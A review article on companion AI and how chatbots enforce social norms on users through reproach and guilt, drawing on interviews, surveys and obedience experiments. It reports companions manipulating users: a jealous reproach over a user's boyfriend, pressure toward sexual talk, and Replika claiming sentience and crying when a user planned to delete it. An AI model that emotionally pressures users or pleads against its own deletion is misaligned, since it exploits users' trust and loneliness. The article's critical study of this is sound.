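# Companion AI in Intimate Roles and Manipulation Through Social Norms

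## Companion AI and the enforcement of social norms

Companion AI is software designed to form a lasting personal bond with a user, as a friend, a confidant or a romantic partner. Most companions are chatbots with a name, a character and some memory of earlier conversations. Because their messages imitate a person's, they can convey approval and disapproval as a person would, and users sometimes change what they say or do in response. Much of this influence works through social norms, the standards of behaviour that a community upholds through approval and disapproval.

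A 21-year-old woman had a romantic relationship with a companion on Character.AI, a platform of chatbot characters. When she mentioned that she also had a boyfriend, the companion replied, "Oh, why do you have another man?" She started calling her boyfriend "my boy best friend" instead, and the companion's replies became a little more positive. Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed her for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, along with fifteen other people who had dated an AI companion as young adults. She did not share her chat history, so the companion's words are quoted from her memory.

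The exchange has four parts. The expectation is that a partner has no other partner, and the woman's mention of her boyfriend breaches it. The companion's question is a sanction, meaning a word or act that conveys approval or disapproval, and its warmer tone afterwards is an approving sanction. The woman's response was compliance, which means doing what a rule or request asks, whether or not one agrees with it. She complied only in her choice of words, since she stopped using the label but stayed with her boyfriend. She did so even though, as she told the interviewers, she "wasn't a very big fan" of the companion's possessiveness.

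### Companions and tools

The usual definition of a companion system comes from *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024), by a group based mostly at Google DeepMind. It defines a companion as a system that seeks affiliation with a specific user by building up a persistent history of interaction with them. A tool or service system deals with people functionally, as a merchant deals with a customer or a police officer with a suspect.

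AI tools and AI companions differ most in their use of memory. A tool can work with or without a history of the user, and keeping one doesn't make it a companion, just as a merchant can remember a regular customer without becoming a friend. A companion needs to remember personal details, such as birthdays and the names of family members. It may also use emotional language and present itself as an individual with a personal tie to the user.

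The line between tools and companions is not clean, and Leibo and colleagues allow that some tools also try to form relationships. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) defines a companion more broadly, as any AI system that provides companionship, whatever its maker intended. This broader definition makes sense because general assistants do become companions in use. Six of Chen and Hiniker's sixteen participants had their relationships on general-purpose chatbots. One of the six talked to Claude and Gemini. Her chatbot wrote an essay on a topic they had been discussing and ended it with "Thanks to my human partner." She asked what it had just written. It replied, "Well, would you be willing?" She said yes, and from then on she considered the relationship romantic.

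### Norms among strangers, rules among friends

The same theory defines norms in terms of conventions, which are patterns of behaviour that people repeat because of precedent. Disapproval can also follow a convention. For example, people in many places reliably frown on anyone who drops litter in a park. When a whole society shares a pattern of sanctioning like this, Leibo and colleagues call the behaviour it encourages a norm. A norm can therefore exist through this shared reaction even if nobody has written the rule down.

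They also say formally what it takes for a sanction to work. Suppose that a person in situation *o*, with memories *m*, performs act *a* with probability *p*(*a* | *o*, *m*). Now change one memory so that disapproval follows the act, and call the altered set *m′*. The person is sensitive to the sanction if, in slightly simplified notation,

*p*(*a* | *o*, *m′*) < *p*(*a* | *o*, *m*).

Disapproval of an act is a sanction if remembering it makes the act less likely. The disapproval may have been directed at someone else, so gossip about another person's scolding is enough. This definition doesn't depend on the feelings of whoever disapproves. Convention determines which words count as disapproval, so a chatbot that produces those words can sanction a user without feeling anything.

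A norm shifts only when a large enough share of people change together. If one person stops minding litter, everyone else still reacts to it, and everyone remembers those reactions. Bad norms are therefore slow to correct, but no single party can rewrite norms to suit itself.

Unlike social norms, the rules between friends or within a family depend on what has already happened between the people involved. If one friend bought the last round in the pub, it is the other's turn. Two people who have bantered for years can trade insults that would offend a stranger, and an employee and a manager may come to an understanding that leaving early on Fridays to collect a child is fine. These rules hold only between the people concerned, and one person's decision can alter them. A single betrayal, for example, may end a friendship and most of its rules. Third parties who have no stake in a quarrel help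 to uphold social norms, whereas friends have to uphold their own rules, largely through anger and resentment.

### What a companion can enforce

On this account, a companion AI belongs in the same category as friends and family, so its disapproval can have two sources of authority. One is a norm the user already learned from their community, such as politeness, fidelity or gratitude. The companion only has to reproach the user for breaking it. The other is a rule that develops from the history the user and companion share, and that has no counterpart outside their conversations.

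Another of Chen and Hiniker's participants met the second kind. Her companion kept steering their conversations towards sex. When she objected, they argued, and the companion replied that the relationship had already reached that stage. It used the history of their own relationship, rather than a general standard of how couples should talk, as the reason she should put up with these conversations.

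The question about "another man" draws on both sources. Fidelity between partners is a widely held norm, but no community has agreed that a woman owes fidelity to a chatbot character, which would make her human boyfriend the intruder. Knox and colleagues list the lack of established norms for human–AI relationships among the likely causes of harmful companion behaviour. The reproach has force because people already accept the norm of fidelity, but with no agreed norm to oppose them, the companion's messages set what fidelity covers.

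When a human couple makes an odd private rule, friends or relatives usually hear about it and may call it unreasonable, and a partner who makes unreasonable demands risks a bad reputation. A chat with an AI companion normally has no witness, and the companion has no other friendships to lose. Users can still describe the companion's rule to a friend or post about it online, and some do, but outsiders can then object only if the person under pressure tells them.

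Applying the theory to companion AI extends it beyond its original scope. Leibo and colleagues explicitly exclude companion products. They discuss friendship for completeness but concentrate on tools, and note that special ethical considerations may apply to systems that build relationships with individual users. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025), written a year later by some of the same researchers, argues that a system that mimics the signals of a person can lead users to feel obligations towards it, which its designer can exploit. The paper distinguishes this from frauds that rely on impersonal trust, such as a chatbot posing as a bank, which need to convince the user for only a few minutes. A companion relies on the expectations of friendship, which grow stronger as the relationship continues. Both papers offer arguments about how people are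 likely to respond, but neither measures how often users obey.

### Who uses companions, and for what

Estimates of how many people have an AI companion vary widely, mostly because surveys ask about different things. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that one in ten used chatbots for emotional support. Only 4% used them for companionship (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). Among adults under 30, one in five got emotional support from chatbots (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) used a broader question and found that 27% of US adults who use the internet have significant emotional or social dealings with AI, though many of them probably wouldn't call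 the chatbot a companion.

British figures are higher. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025, and 20.2% had tried a companion on a platform such as Replika or Character.AI. Nearly a third of them had done so only once or twice, while about 44% used one at least weekly (roughly 9% of the whole sample). The respondents came from an online panel whose members are probably more enthusiastic about technology than the general public, and Enock and Margetts warn that their overall usage rates are likely to be too high for the country. Among people who used any chatbot weekly, 31% used one at least occasionally for personal and emotional support and 14% for role-play with characters. Women were more likely to seek support and men to role-play, and younger people did more of both.

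Estimates for teenagers vary even more. Knox and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate by Common Sense Media, a US organisation, that 52% of American teenagers interact with AI companions at least a few times a month. *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* (Silberling, 2026) reports a Pew survey of the same age group, in which 12% used AI for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation. Both surveys can be right if many teenagers chat with companions for fun.

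The surveys agree more closely on which products people use, with most companionship happening on general-purpose assistants. *Measuring Machine Companionship* (2025) surveyed 467 people who had an AI companion, and 74.9% of the companions they described ran on a general-purpose model such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Dedicated apps such as Replika, Kindroid and Character.AI accounted for 19.7%, and chatbots inside social platforms for most of the rest. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults and found that a third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose systems and seldom through dedicated products. It also tested 100 leading models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones showed more relationship-seeking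 behavior.

Dedicated companion products are still large. Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, cite more than 660 million users since launch for XiaoIce, a Microsoft chatbot built around emotional rapport, though this cumulative total is a poor guide to how many people talk to it now. Companions also appear in other products. Knox and colleagues mention a flirtatious character in the Grok app, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and talking stuffed animals for children as young as three.

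In *Measuring Machine Companionship*, 41.3% of the companions were intimates (friends, spouses, siblings or romantic partners). Another 30.8% were advisers, mentors, teachers or therapists, and smaller shares were casual acquaintances or more like colleagues. The role matters for norms because it determines which reproaches sound natural. Few people would find it strange for a mentor to complain about skipped practice. A mentor who asked where the user spent the night would be out of line, but the question might be acceptable from a romantic partner. Users spent an average of 5.5 hours a week with their companions, though individual answers ranged from five minutes to 63 hours.

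### Knowing that it is software

The worry about norms applies even to users who know that a chatbot is not human, though deceiving people about this is also a real problem. When Enock and Margetts asked weekly chatbot users how human-like their conversations felt, only 5.3% answered "completely", and most chose "slightly" or "moderately". Even the 5.3% were describing a feeling, which they could have had while knowing what a chatbot is.

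In Chen and Hiniker's study, a 22-year-old man used to send his ChatGPT companion photos of the terrible staff meals at his work. It replied that it wished it could cook for him. "She actually knows that she's virtual and I also know it myself," he said, but he was still "deeply, deeply moved." He would have learned nothing new from a notice that he was talking to an AI. Another participant, lonely on a trip, got a restaurant tip from a companion that claimed to have eaten there with colleagues. She knew the story was invented, but it still made her feel less lonely. More generally, Li and colleagues write that users may implicitly attribute a mind to a system even when they explicitly know that it is artificial.

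Some users come to believe more than the facts support. One woman in the study asked her companion whether he would find her if he entered the real world, and his yes persuaded her that he "probably really did love me". Other users become attached while knowing what the companion is, and correcting false beliefs would not remove that attachment. Even if comfort works on people who know better, disapproval may not work as well. Experiments are needed to test whether people who are moved by a kind message would also obey a reproachful one.

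### The ethical questions

The boyfriend episode raises the question of pressure. A reproach ordinarily gives people a reason to reconsider because it shows that somebody minds. If nobody minds, it is unclear how much weight that reason should carry. Whether appealing to it counts as manipulation depends on how manipulation is defined, which is disputed.

Pressure from a companion also affects people more when they have come to rely on it for comfort. Knox and colleagues count a companion as harmful if it leaves people worse off than they would be without it or with a more responsibly designed one. By that standard, a jealous companion can harm a lonely user even if it is better than no company at all.

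The one-sidedness of the bond is part of its appeal. Users in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) liked that a companion asked for little effort and spared them the guilt of burdening friends, and one called the relationship "mostly one-sided". Once a companion starts to make demands, the user loses that ease without gaining a mutual relationship. No one has shown that the software can feel guilt or loss, as the user can.

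The private rules between a user and a companion also involve a company that the user doesn't see in the conversation. It writes the character's instructions and earns money when the user stays. A friendship between two people would not last long if one of them enforced rules on the other for a business.

But a companion that approved of everything would hardly be better. Leibo and colleagues imagine a user who sends extremist jokes to a companion, perhaps just to see how it responds. If the companion plays along, the user may conclude that people in general find such jokes acceptable.

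## Why a companion's disapproval carries weight

Users sometimes comply with a companion's reproach even though they know that the software isn't hurt, that it won't complain to mutual friends, and that they can close the app at any time. One reason is that people tend to treat machines politely, a habit psychologists noticed decades before chatbots could converse well. The habit is fairly weak by itself, but it probably matters more once a user has formed a relationship with the companion.

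### Politeness towards computers

In the early 1990s, Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford University tested whether people are polite to computers. Their work led to the "computers are social actors" (CASA) theory, which holds that people apply social rules, without thinking about it, to machines that give social cues such as language or praise. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) gives a full account of the original experiment.

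A desktop computer taught students 20 facts about American culture, gave them a 12-question test, and displayed praise for its own teaching alongside the results. Ten students then rated the session on the same computer, and ten on an identical machine in the next room, using adjectives such as "friendly", "competent" and "fair". Ratings averaged 5.6 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other. People usually give kinder answers when an interviewer asks about the interviewer's own work than when a third party asks, and the students treated the computer the same way. Ratings also varied less on the same machine, which the researchers took as a sign of white lies. The students were this polite even though they used computers every day and the software had no face or voice and never used the word "I".

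*The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) summarises other experiments in the series, which found that people applied gender stereotypes to computers with gendered cues and favoured computers on their own team, even while denying that a computer deserved social treatment. Nass and his co-author Byron Reeves argued that people evolved an automatic response to praise or courtesy, and no separate one for machines, because only living things behaved socially for almost all of human history. They distinguished this response from anthropomorphism, in which a person consciously believes that an object has human qualities. If they were right, knowing that a companion is software gives only limited protection, because the response doesn't depend on what the user believes.

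### What later studies changed

Reeves and Nass expected the effect to hold for everyone and to survive experience with computers. When Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment with 132 people, the effect disappeared, and the average rating was 5.7 on both machines. Heyselaar suggests that people treat a technology socially only while it is new. Computers that taught and praised people were new in the early 1990s.

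Heyselaar acknowledges another possible explanation. People now tend to assume that all computers are connected, so participants in the next room may also have been polite because they thought the first machine would receive their answers. The scores fit this explanation, since both groups rated the computer about as highly as the polite group had in 1994. But ratings from different countries, three decades apart, are hard to compare, and the original study had only ten people in each group.

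Chatbots may still be new enough for the effect to apply. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that they are, and that they give richer social cues than a desktop computer could. *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) also accepts the core of the theory, with desktop computers a possible exception. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* revises the theory by proposing that people who spend a lot of time with machines gradually learn separate habits for dealing with them. They still respond socially to a chatbot, but by rules they have learned for chatbots. Research reviewed in *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) is consistent with this, since it found that politeness towards AI declines faster over the course of an interaction than politeness between humans.

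The broadest evidence comes from *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025), which pooled 146 studies comparing how people treat an artificial partner with how they treat a human who performs equally well. Differences are given as Hedges' *g*, measured in standard deviations, where 0 means no difference and 0.5 a medium one. People were less generous and helpful to the artificial partner (*g* = −0.65) and showed less moral engagement, which covers moral acts, moral intentions and feelings of guilt (*g* = −0.38). But they relied on the artificial partner about as much as on a human (−0.02), disclosed as much about themselves (0.03) and went along with it as readily (−0.004). This last measure includes taking the partner's advice.

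A reproach works largely through guilt, and people feel some guilt towards machines, though less than towards other people. But they confide in machines about as freely as in people, and confiding is one way closeness starts. The studies mostly covered games, lessons, service encounters and the like, so they provide little evidence about a companion someone has talked to every night for a year.

A machine that acts hurt may just annoy people who have no relationship with it. Alberts, Lyngs and Van Kleek (2024), in *Computers as Bad Social Actors*, surveyed 80 smartphone users about automated messages they disliked and studied 11 of them more closely. The complaints included apps that made users feel guilty, fussed over them like a worried parent or turned passive-aggressive. Participants also found friendly language off-putting when it didn't suit the system's role. A companion can acquire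 the standing to express hurt that a shopping app lacks.

### How a chat becomes a relationship

Many people in these relationships weren't looking for one. In *Large Language Lovers* (2026), all the people interviewed and most of those surveyed said that companionship wasn't their goal when they started talking to an AI. Most had wanted help with work or creative projects.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* describes several design features that move people from the first kind of use to the second. In it, Leibo and colleagues call companionship an "attack vector", a computer security term for the route an attacker takes into a system. Here the route is the set of expectations people bring to friendship. Each feature makes those expectations seem more fitting, which gives the companion's disapproval more weight.

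Memory comes first because friends expect to take turns and return favours, which requires a record of what has happened. In a two-month study that the paper cites, children found companion robots more engaging when the robots remembered them. Memory also makes many reproaches possible, since a system can't complain about a broken promise if it has no record of the promise.

A companion's disapproval carries more weight when its character is stable. Many language models will adopt any personality on request, which is useful in a tool but makes it hard to form a bond. When a companion's personality shifts, some users stop seeing it as a unique individual. Disapproval is easy to dismiss when it comes from a character that would have said the opposite an hour ago, but a character that has been consistent for months appears to have standards that the user can fail to meet. Personalisation adds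 to this effect. Leibo and colleagues compare a generic assistant to a public utility, while one that has adapted to a single user may come to seem irreplaceable. Its disapproval then feels like the judgement of someone who knows the user well.

In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had 492 students spend 15 minutes exchanging answers with a partner, using a procedure designed to make strangers feel close quickly. The partner's answers came either from real people or from PaLM 2, an older Google model, writing as invented students. When participants thought their partner was human, the AI's answers to personal questions made them feel closer than real people's answers did, seemingly because the AI's answers included more self-disclosure. Participants who were told that their partner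 was an AI felt less close, but they still felt some closeness, even though the lives it described were invented.

That study measured how close people felt to a partner, not whether they did what it asked. It also excluded people with mental health difficulties, who may be among those a companion affects most. Still, it helps explain why there are two conflicting readings of an older experiment, in which people who chatted with a bot called Mitsuku for three weeks felt less close to it with each conversation. Heyselaar attributes this to novelty wearing off. Another explanation is that Mitsuku was predictable, shared no history with the user, and neither made nor invited intimate disclosures. Modern companions do much better on all of these, so closeness to them may not fade in the same way.

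The last feature is claimed vulnerability. A companion might tell the user that it needs to "rest". Leibo and colleagues suggest that such limits draw on the motives that lead people to protect children. The user then owes support as well as receiving it. The researchers add that lonely people may be especially susceptible, but they present this as an argument about design and note that there are no rigorous long-term studies yet.

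### Which rules people apply to an AI partner

The type of relationship also affects which complaints seem reasonable. "You never ask how I am" would be absurd from tax software but is an ordinary complaint from a friend. Psychologists have a theory of this, called relational norms, and Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, apply it to AI. It says that relationships serve four basic functions:

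- **Care** means giving help because the other person needs it, without expecting repayment.
- **Transaction** means keeping track of what each side gives and receives, so that the exchange stays fair.
- **Hierarchy** means that one party has more authority, ideally in a way that benefits both.
- **Mating** covers finding and keeping a sexual partner.

Each kind of relationship calls for some of these functions and rules out others, to varying degrees. Americans, for example, expect siblings to care strongly for each other, with little transaction or hierarchy, and firmly reject mating between them. These expectations also predict moral judgements. *The need for an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms* (Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues, 2025) reports that people think it worse to refuse a reasonable order from a boss than from someone with less authority over them,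 and worse to neglect a friend's emotional needs than those of someone less close. The theory predicted such judgements better than genetic relatedness or social closeness did.

A companion presented as a friend invites the norm of care, and a romantic one also invites the norm of mating. Care is awkward to apply to software because the theory expects partners to meet each other's needs, and Earp and colleagues assume that current AI systems have no welfare to protect. But a companion can say it feels sad, and users may spend time comforting it. People in caring relationships aren't supposed to keep count of what they give, so a user who has already spent an hour with it can't easily say they have done their share.

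A companion's side of the relationship depends on the company that runs it. Earp and colleagues compare this to parents hiring a nanny. The nanny's care is also part of a paid contract, but good parents would worry about the child if the nanny had to leave, and the nanny might worry too. A company has no such concern for its users unless that concern is profitable. If the company makes this clear, users may feel that their AI friend doesn't really care about them, but if it plays this down, they may trust the companion more than they should.

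People may not accept these norms for AI at all. In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Interaction*, Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues asked 432 US adults to imagine the world ten years from now and judge how each party should behave in seven kinds of relationship, such as teacher and student or close friends. Some read about two humans, and others about a human and a superintelligent AI. Participants tended to resist care and mating norms when one partner was an AI, and the gap between human and AI pairings was widest for romantic partners. They also wanted humans to keep at least equal authority in nearly every role, and thought even a student should have as much authority as an AI teacher.

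Taken at face value, this counts against the idea that companions can make people feel obliged. If most people think they owe an AI friend little care, its hurt feelings shouldn't move them much. But participants were judging an imaginary future relationship, and most of them probably had no companion of their own. They were also saying how people should behave, which can differ from how people actually behave. The earlier paper by Reinecke and colleagues cites evidence that people may act as though an AI wants money while explicitly denying that it wants anything.

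People with AI partners seem less certain about which relationship norms apply. Participants in *The Fragility of AI Companionship* (2026) questioned whether loyalty and exclusivity could or should apply to a nonhuman partner. It is presumably easier to talk someone into a rule they have doubts about than one they firmly reject.

The finding about authority also suggests that disapproval would work best as an appeal for care rather than a command. People who don't want to take orders from an AI may resist a companion that gives them, but one that says it feels neglected claims no authority. Replika users have described many such appeals.

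### Feeling obliged to a companion

Luka, the company behind Replika, advertised it as a friend with "no judgment, drama, or social anxiety involved". *Too human and not human enough* (Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues, 2022) analysed 582 posts about mental health written between 2017 and 2021 on a Reddit forum for Replika users. Many users valued the support they got, but some also felt responsible for the app. They described their Replika as having needs and emotions of its own, which they tried to attend to.

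The app encouraged this. Replika often told users that it felt lonely and had missed them. It described itself as "real" and "alive", and when users asked whether it was sentient, it gave answers like "I might be". One user felt guilty for not talking to it enough and pictured it waiting by the phone. Another told their Replika that they planned to delete it, and it "began to cry". The user deleted it anyway and asked the forum how to cope with the guilt. A third felt "extreme guilt" for having "raised" a depressed Replika through their own negativity, but couldn't delete it because it was their best friend.

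Laestadius and colleagues use the term "role-taking" for when a person looks at their own wishes from their partner's point of view. Role-taking sets emotional dependence on a companion apart from other kinds of dependence on technology. People who can't stop scrolling through social media, for example, don't usually worry that the app feels abandoned.

Role-taking also means that a companion's disapproval can influence a user without being expressed each time. The user who pictured the Replika waiting by the phone supplied the reproach themselves. Earlier messages about loneliness would have been enough for them to know what it was likely to say. This fits the definition of a sanction as something that makes an act less likely when a person remembers it.

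Some of these users believed, or half believed, that Replika was sentient, while others didn't. One wrote both that "she's not real" and that they "really" loved each other. Monti et al. (2026) argue that Replika invites or demands emotional attention where reciprocity is "structurally impossible". A user may put real effort into comforting it even though nobody receives the comfort.

The study can't show how common any of this is. The researchers searched for posts containing words related to mental health, on a forum whose users were interested enough in Replika to write about it. Harmful experiences came up in 218 posts and positive ones in 144, but people may be more likely to post when something has gone wrong. The posts do show that some users feel obliged to a companion, sometimes even when they know it is an AI.

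### A simple model of compliance

A simple model, offered only as an illustration, shows how these influences might combine. Suppose that a chatbot asks a user to do something, and that complying has a cost *c* in time, money or freedom. If the user refuses, the chatbot expresses disapproval with probability *p*, and that disapproval hurts by an amount *s*, measured in the same units as *c*. A user who weighs only these things will comply when

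*c* < *p* × *s*.

Suppose a chatbot asks someone to stay for ten more minutes when they are about to go to bed, and they value the lost sleep at 2 units (all numbers here are invented). An unfamiliar chatbot on a shop's website might respond to a refusal with a disappointed message half the time (*p* = 0.5), and the message would barely hurt (*s* = 1). The expected hurt is 0.5, which is less than 2, so the user closes the window. Even if the message were certain, the expected hurt would be only 1, and the user would still leave.

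Suppose that the request comes from a companion the user has talked to for two years. It complains 60% of the time (*p* = 0.6), and its complaints sting (*s* = 8). The expected hurt is 4.8, so the user stays up. They would also agree to anything else that burdened them by less than 4.8 units. If the companion complained only 20% of the time, the expected hurt would fall to 1.6, and the user would go to bed.

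Memory mainly affects *p*, because a companion that remembers the user's promises can notice when they break one. Closeness and claimed vulnerability raise *s*, and loneliness probably does too. Telling users that the companion is an AI should lower *s* but may not eliminate it, if disapproval works like the closeness that Kleinert and colleagues measured. The developer can change *p* quickly by making the companion complain more or less often, but *s* takes longer to build up and comes partly from the user's own life.

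The model leaves out approval, although a user may comply because they want the companion to be pleased with them. It also leaves out people who comply because they agree with the request, and people who get fed up with being guilt-tripped and do the opposite. Nor does it account for the guilt a user may feel even when they expect no reproach. Counting that guilt as a sanction that always arrives would make the model fit almost any behaviour and explain very little.

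The model's biggest omission is automatic politeness. The students in Nass's experiment had nothing to fear from a desktop computer, so *p* × *s* was zero for them. The model predicts that they would be honest if softening their answers had any downside at all, but they were polite anyway. Many people who thank a chatbot or answer one last question before leaving are probably also being polite automatically.

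The two explanations also differ on how a companion's influence should change over time. If users comply mostly out of automatic politeness, the influence should be strongest early on and then fade, as politeness towards AI seems to. If they comply because disapproval from someone close to them hurts, the influence should grow as the relationship gets longer.

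## Experiments on obeying rules enforced by machines

Most people will give up money to follow a rule that nobody enforces, and about as many do so when the rule comes from an AI as when it comes from another person. People who weighed only the money against the discomfort of disapproval would never do this. Experiments have had mixed results on what happens when a machine also punishes people or gives them orders, and nearly all of them used machines that the participants had only just encountered.

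### An arbitrary rule from ChatGPT

Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026), in *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, gave 977 Americans an online task in which obedience cost money. Twenty coins appeared on a screen, and one vanished every second until the participant pressed a stop button. Each remaining coin was worth ten cents. The rule was to wait until a minus sign on the screen turned into a plus, which took 12 seconds. Anyone who waited earned at most 80 cents, while anyone who pressed at once earned $2. Participants knew that breaking the rule carried no penalty and harmed nobody.

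Of the 977 participants, 487 read that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and the other 490 read that it came from another user of Prolific, the website that recruited them. Compliance was 64.3% for ChatGPT's rule and 63.9% for the person's, and the samples were large enough to rule out a difference of more than 6.7 percentage points.

Suri and colleagues explain rule-following with a framework called CRISP, in which compliance (C) depends on respect for rules (R), incentives (I), social expectations (S) and social preferences (P), meaning concern for how one's choice affects others. In the coins task, the incentives favour breaking the rule and the choice affects nobody else, so only respect for rules and social expectations can explain why people comply. To measure the effect of expectations, the researchers asked participants whether they would follow the rule if a given share of other people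 disapproved of breaking it, with real money depending on the answers. When at most a fifth disapproved, about 44% would comply, both among those given ChatGPT's rule and among those given a person's. When more than four-fifths disapproved, 74% would follow ChatGPT's rule and 80% would follow the person's, a difference that could be due to chance. More than a third would comply however many people disapproved.

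Disapproval therefore had a strong effect, but it came from other people. ChatGPT expressed none and appeared only in a line of the instructions. Participants may have obeyed the rule just because it was part of the instructions for a study that paid them. This fits earlier experiments, in which between half and two-thirds of people obeyed similar rules from an experimenter, and it made little difference whether the rule came from a political ally or an opponent. Attributing a rule to an AI doesn't seem to weaken it, but the experiment didn't test whether an AI can enforce a rule.

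### Norms in cooperation games

Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, tested whether people keep to a norm of cooperation when an AI joins their group. Their 236 participants played in groups of three people and one bot. In each of ten rounds, every member received 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a shared account. The game increased the total by half and divided it equally among the four members. Each token contributed returned only 0.375 tokens to the person who gave it, so each member earned most by contributing nothing, but the group earned most if everyone contributed everything. Some participants were told that the fourth member was human, and others that it was an AI.

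Average contributions under the two labels differed by only 0.4 tokens, and the researchers could exclude a difference of more than 5. Under both labels, people gave more after rounds in which the others had given more, and they held similar views about which contributions were acceptable. Those with an AI in the group were slightly less likely to say they had adjusted to the group's expectations.

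However, the game made the bot very hard to notice. Participants saw only the group's total, and they contributed about as much alongside a bot that gave nothing as alongside one that gave everything. Since the bot's behaviour had no clear effect, its label was very unlikely to have one. Mutzner and colleagues accept that their result may hold only where nobody can see who did what. They also distinguish following a norm from enforcing it, because group members could not punish each other.

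In many other games, people have cooperated less with a partner they took for a machine than with one they took for a human, a gap known as the "machine penalty". *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* describes the gap as a consistent finding, but reports that it disappeared when AI agents behaved fairly rather than selfishly or altruistically. Mutzner and colleagues cite a game with nearly 2,000 participants in which group members could reward or punish each other. Either option increased cooperation with partners that people took for machines, but the penalty disappeared only when members had both.

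In a two-player game, a partner can punish by withdrawing cooperation. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play repeated games of this kind, most of them against a chatbot running on GPT-5.2. In each round, each player earned 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 37 and the other earned nothing. After each round there was an 80% chance of another.

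The chatbot usually cooperated first and then copied its partner's moves, but after a betrayal it defected for longer than people do. This can lower the betrayer's score. Against a partner that never cooperates again after a betrayal, a player who defects from the start can expect 37 + (0.8 × 17) ÷ 0.2 = 105 points, compared with 30 ÷ 0.2 = 150 from lasting cooperation.

Even so, participants cooperated with the chatbot in only 49% of rounds when they couldn't talk to it. A single chat before the game raised this to 84%, and a chat before every round to 85%. The threat of punishment existed in all three conditions, so the conversation probably accounts for most of the increase. People who chatted with a human partner before every round cooperated about eight percentage points less often than those who chatted with the AI, though this gap was borderline significant and faded in the later games.

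Participants also kept almost all their promises to cooperate with the chatbot. Keeping a promise was profitable here, so the result is limited evidence about guilt or loyalty. A companion's request may bring the user no benefit.

### Punishment and orders from robots

Jois and Wagner (2021), in *What Happens When Robots Punish?*, found that people obeyed a robot less than they obeyed a person. Forty people sorted coloured chips while wearing a plywood exoskeleton on their arms, and earned a $3 bonus for sorting 40 chips in two minutes. Whenever they made a mistake or worked too slowly, a recorded voice ordered them to stop for ten seconds. In one of the two rounds the exoskeleton also locked their arms, though a determined participant could work around it. For half the participants, the robot punished automatically and the voice was synthetic, while for the other half the experimenter pressed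 a button to punish them and the voice was the experimenter's own.

People obeyed every punishment in 30 of the 40 rounds when the experimenter was in charge, but in only 21 of 40 when the robot was. Jois and Wagner hadn't expected anyone to disobey, so they planned no analysis of it in advance. Their statistical test also treated the 80 rounds as independent, although each person took part in two.

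Another problem is that the robot group made about two more mistakes per round, so it had more punishments to obey. Suppose that everyone obeys any single punishment with probability *q*, so the chance of obeying all *n* in a round is *q*ⁿ. If the experimenter's group averaged three punishments a round (an invented figure), its full compliance in 75% of rounds implies a *q* of about 0.91. With five punishments, the same people would fully comply in about 62% of rounds. The robot group fully complied in 53%, so more than half of the gap could come from the larger number of punishments. People who kept sorting during a punishment may also have made more mistakes because of it.

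In a Polish experiment, participants obeyed a robot as often as they obeyed a professor. *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023) adapted Stanley Milgram's studies from the 1960s, in which an experimenter told participants to give increasingly strong electric shocks to a "learner", who was an actor and received none. A robot gave the orders to 20 people, and a professor gave them to another 20. For ethical reasons, this version stopped at the tenth button. In each group, 18 people (90%) pressed all ten. According to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*, the two people who disobeyed the professor refused at buttons seven and nine, and the two who disobeyed the robot both refused at button eight.

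With 20 people per group, the margin of error on the difference is about 19 percentage points either way, so people could be considerably less obedient to robots than to humans without this experiment detecting it. The procedure also leaves little room for a human experimenter to get more obedience than a robot. An earlier Polish replication with a human experimenter, covered in the British magazine The Psychologist, also reached 90% obedience.

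The same team later gave participants a duller task, changing the extensions of computer files one after another. They were supervised by a human or by a humanoid robot called Pepper, which encouraged them whenever they paused for more than ten seconds. SWPS University, where the researchers work, reports that 63% obeyed the robot and 75% the human. People supervised by the robot also worked much more slowly, changing an average of 224 files, compared with 355 for those supervised by the human. Researchers at the University of Manitoba, who devised the task, had found a wider gap, with 46% obeying a small humanoid robot and 86% a human. The task had no evident purpose in either experiment, so people had little reason to continue except the supervisor's authority.

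### Reproaches and pleas

A companion AI can't physically restrain a user, but it can scold or plead. In one video experiment, 98 people in the United States watched a lifelike android called ERICA respond to someone who had ignored a polite reminder. The person was breaking a diet, smoking where it was forbidden or flouting COVID-19 guidance. Viewers rated displeasure and anger more highly when the behaviour could harm others, but no tone was clearly rated best for the diet. They also rated their own willingness to comply, but these ratings are weak evidence of what they would do, because none of them had broken a rule and the android was scolding somebody else.

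Jois and Wagner describe a field trial in which a humanoid robot approached people who were using their phones while walking and asked them to stop. More people complied when the robot imitated a security guard telling someone off than when it imitated a friendly guard. Each encounter was brief, and putting a phone away takes very little effort.

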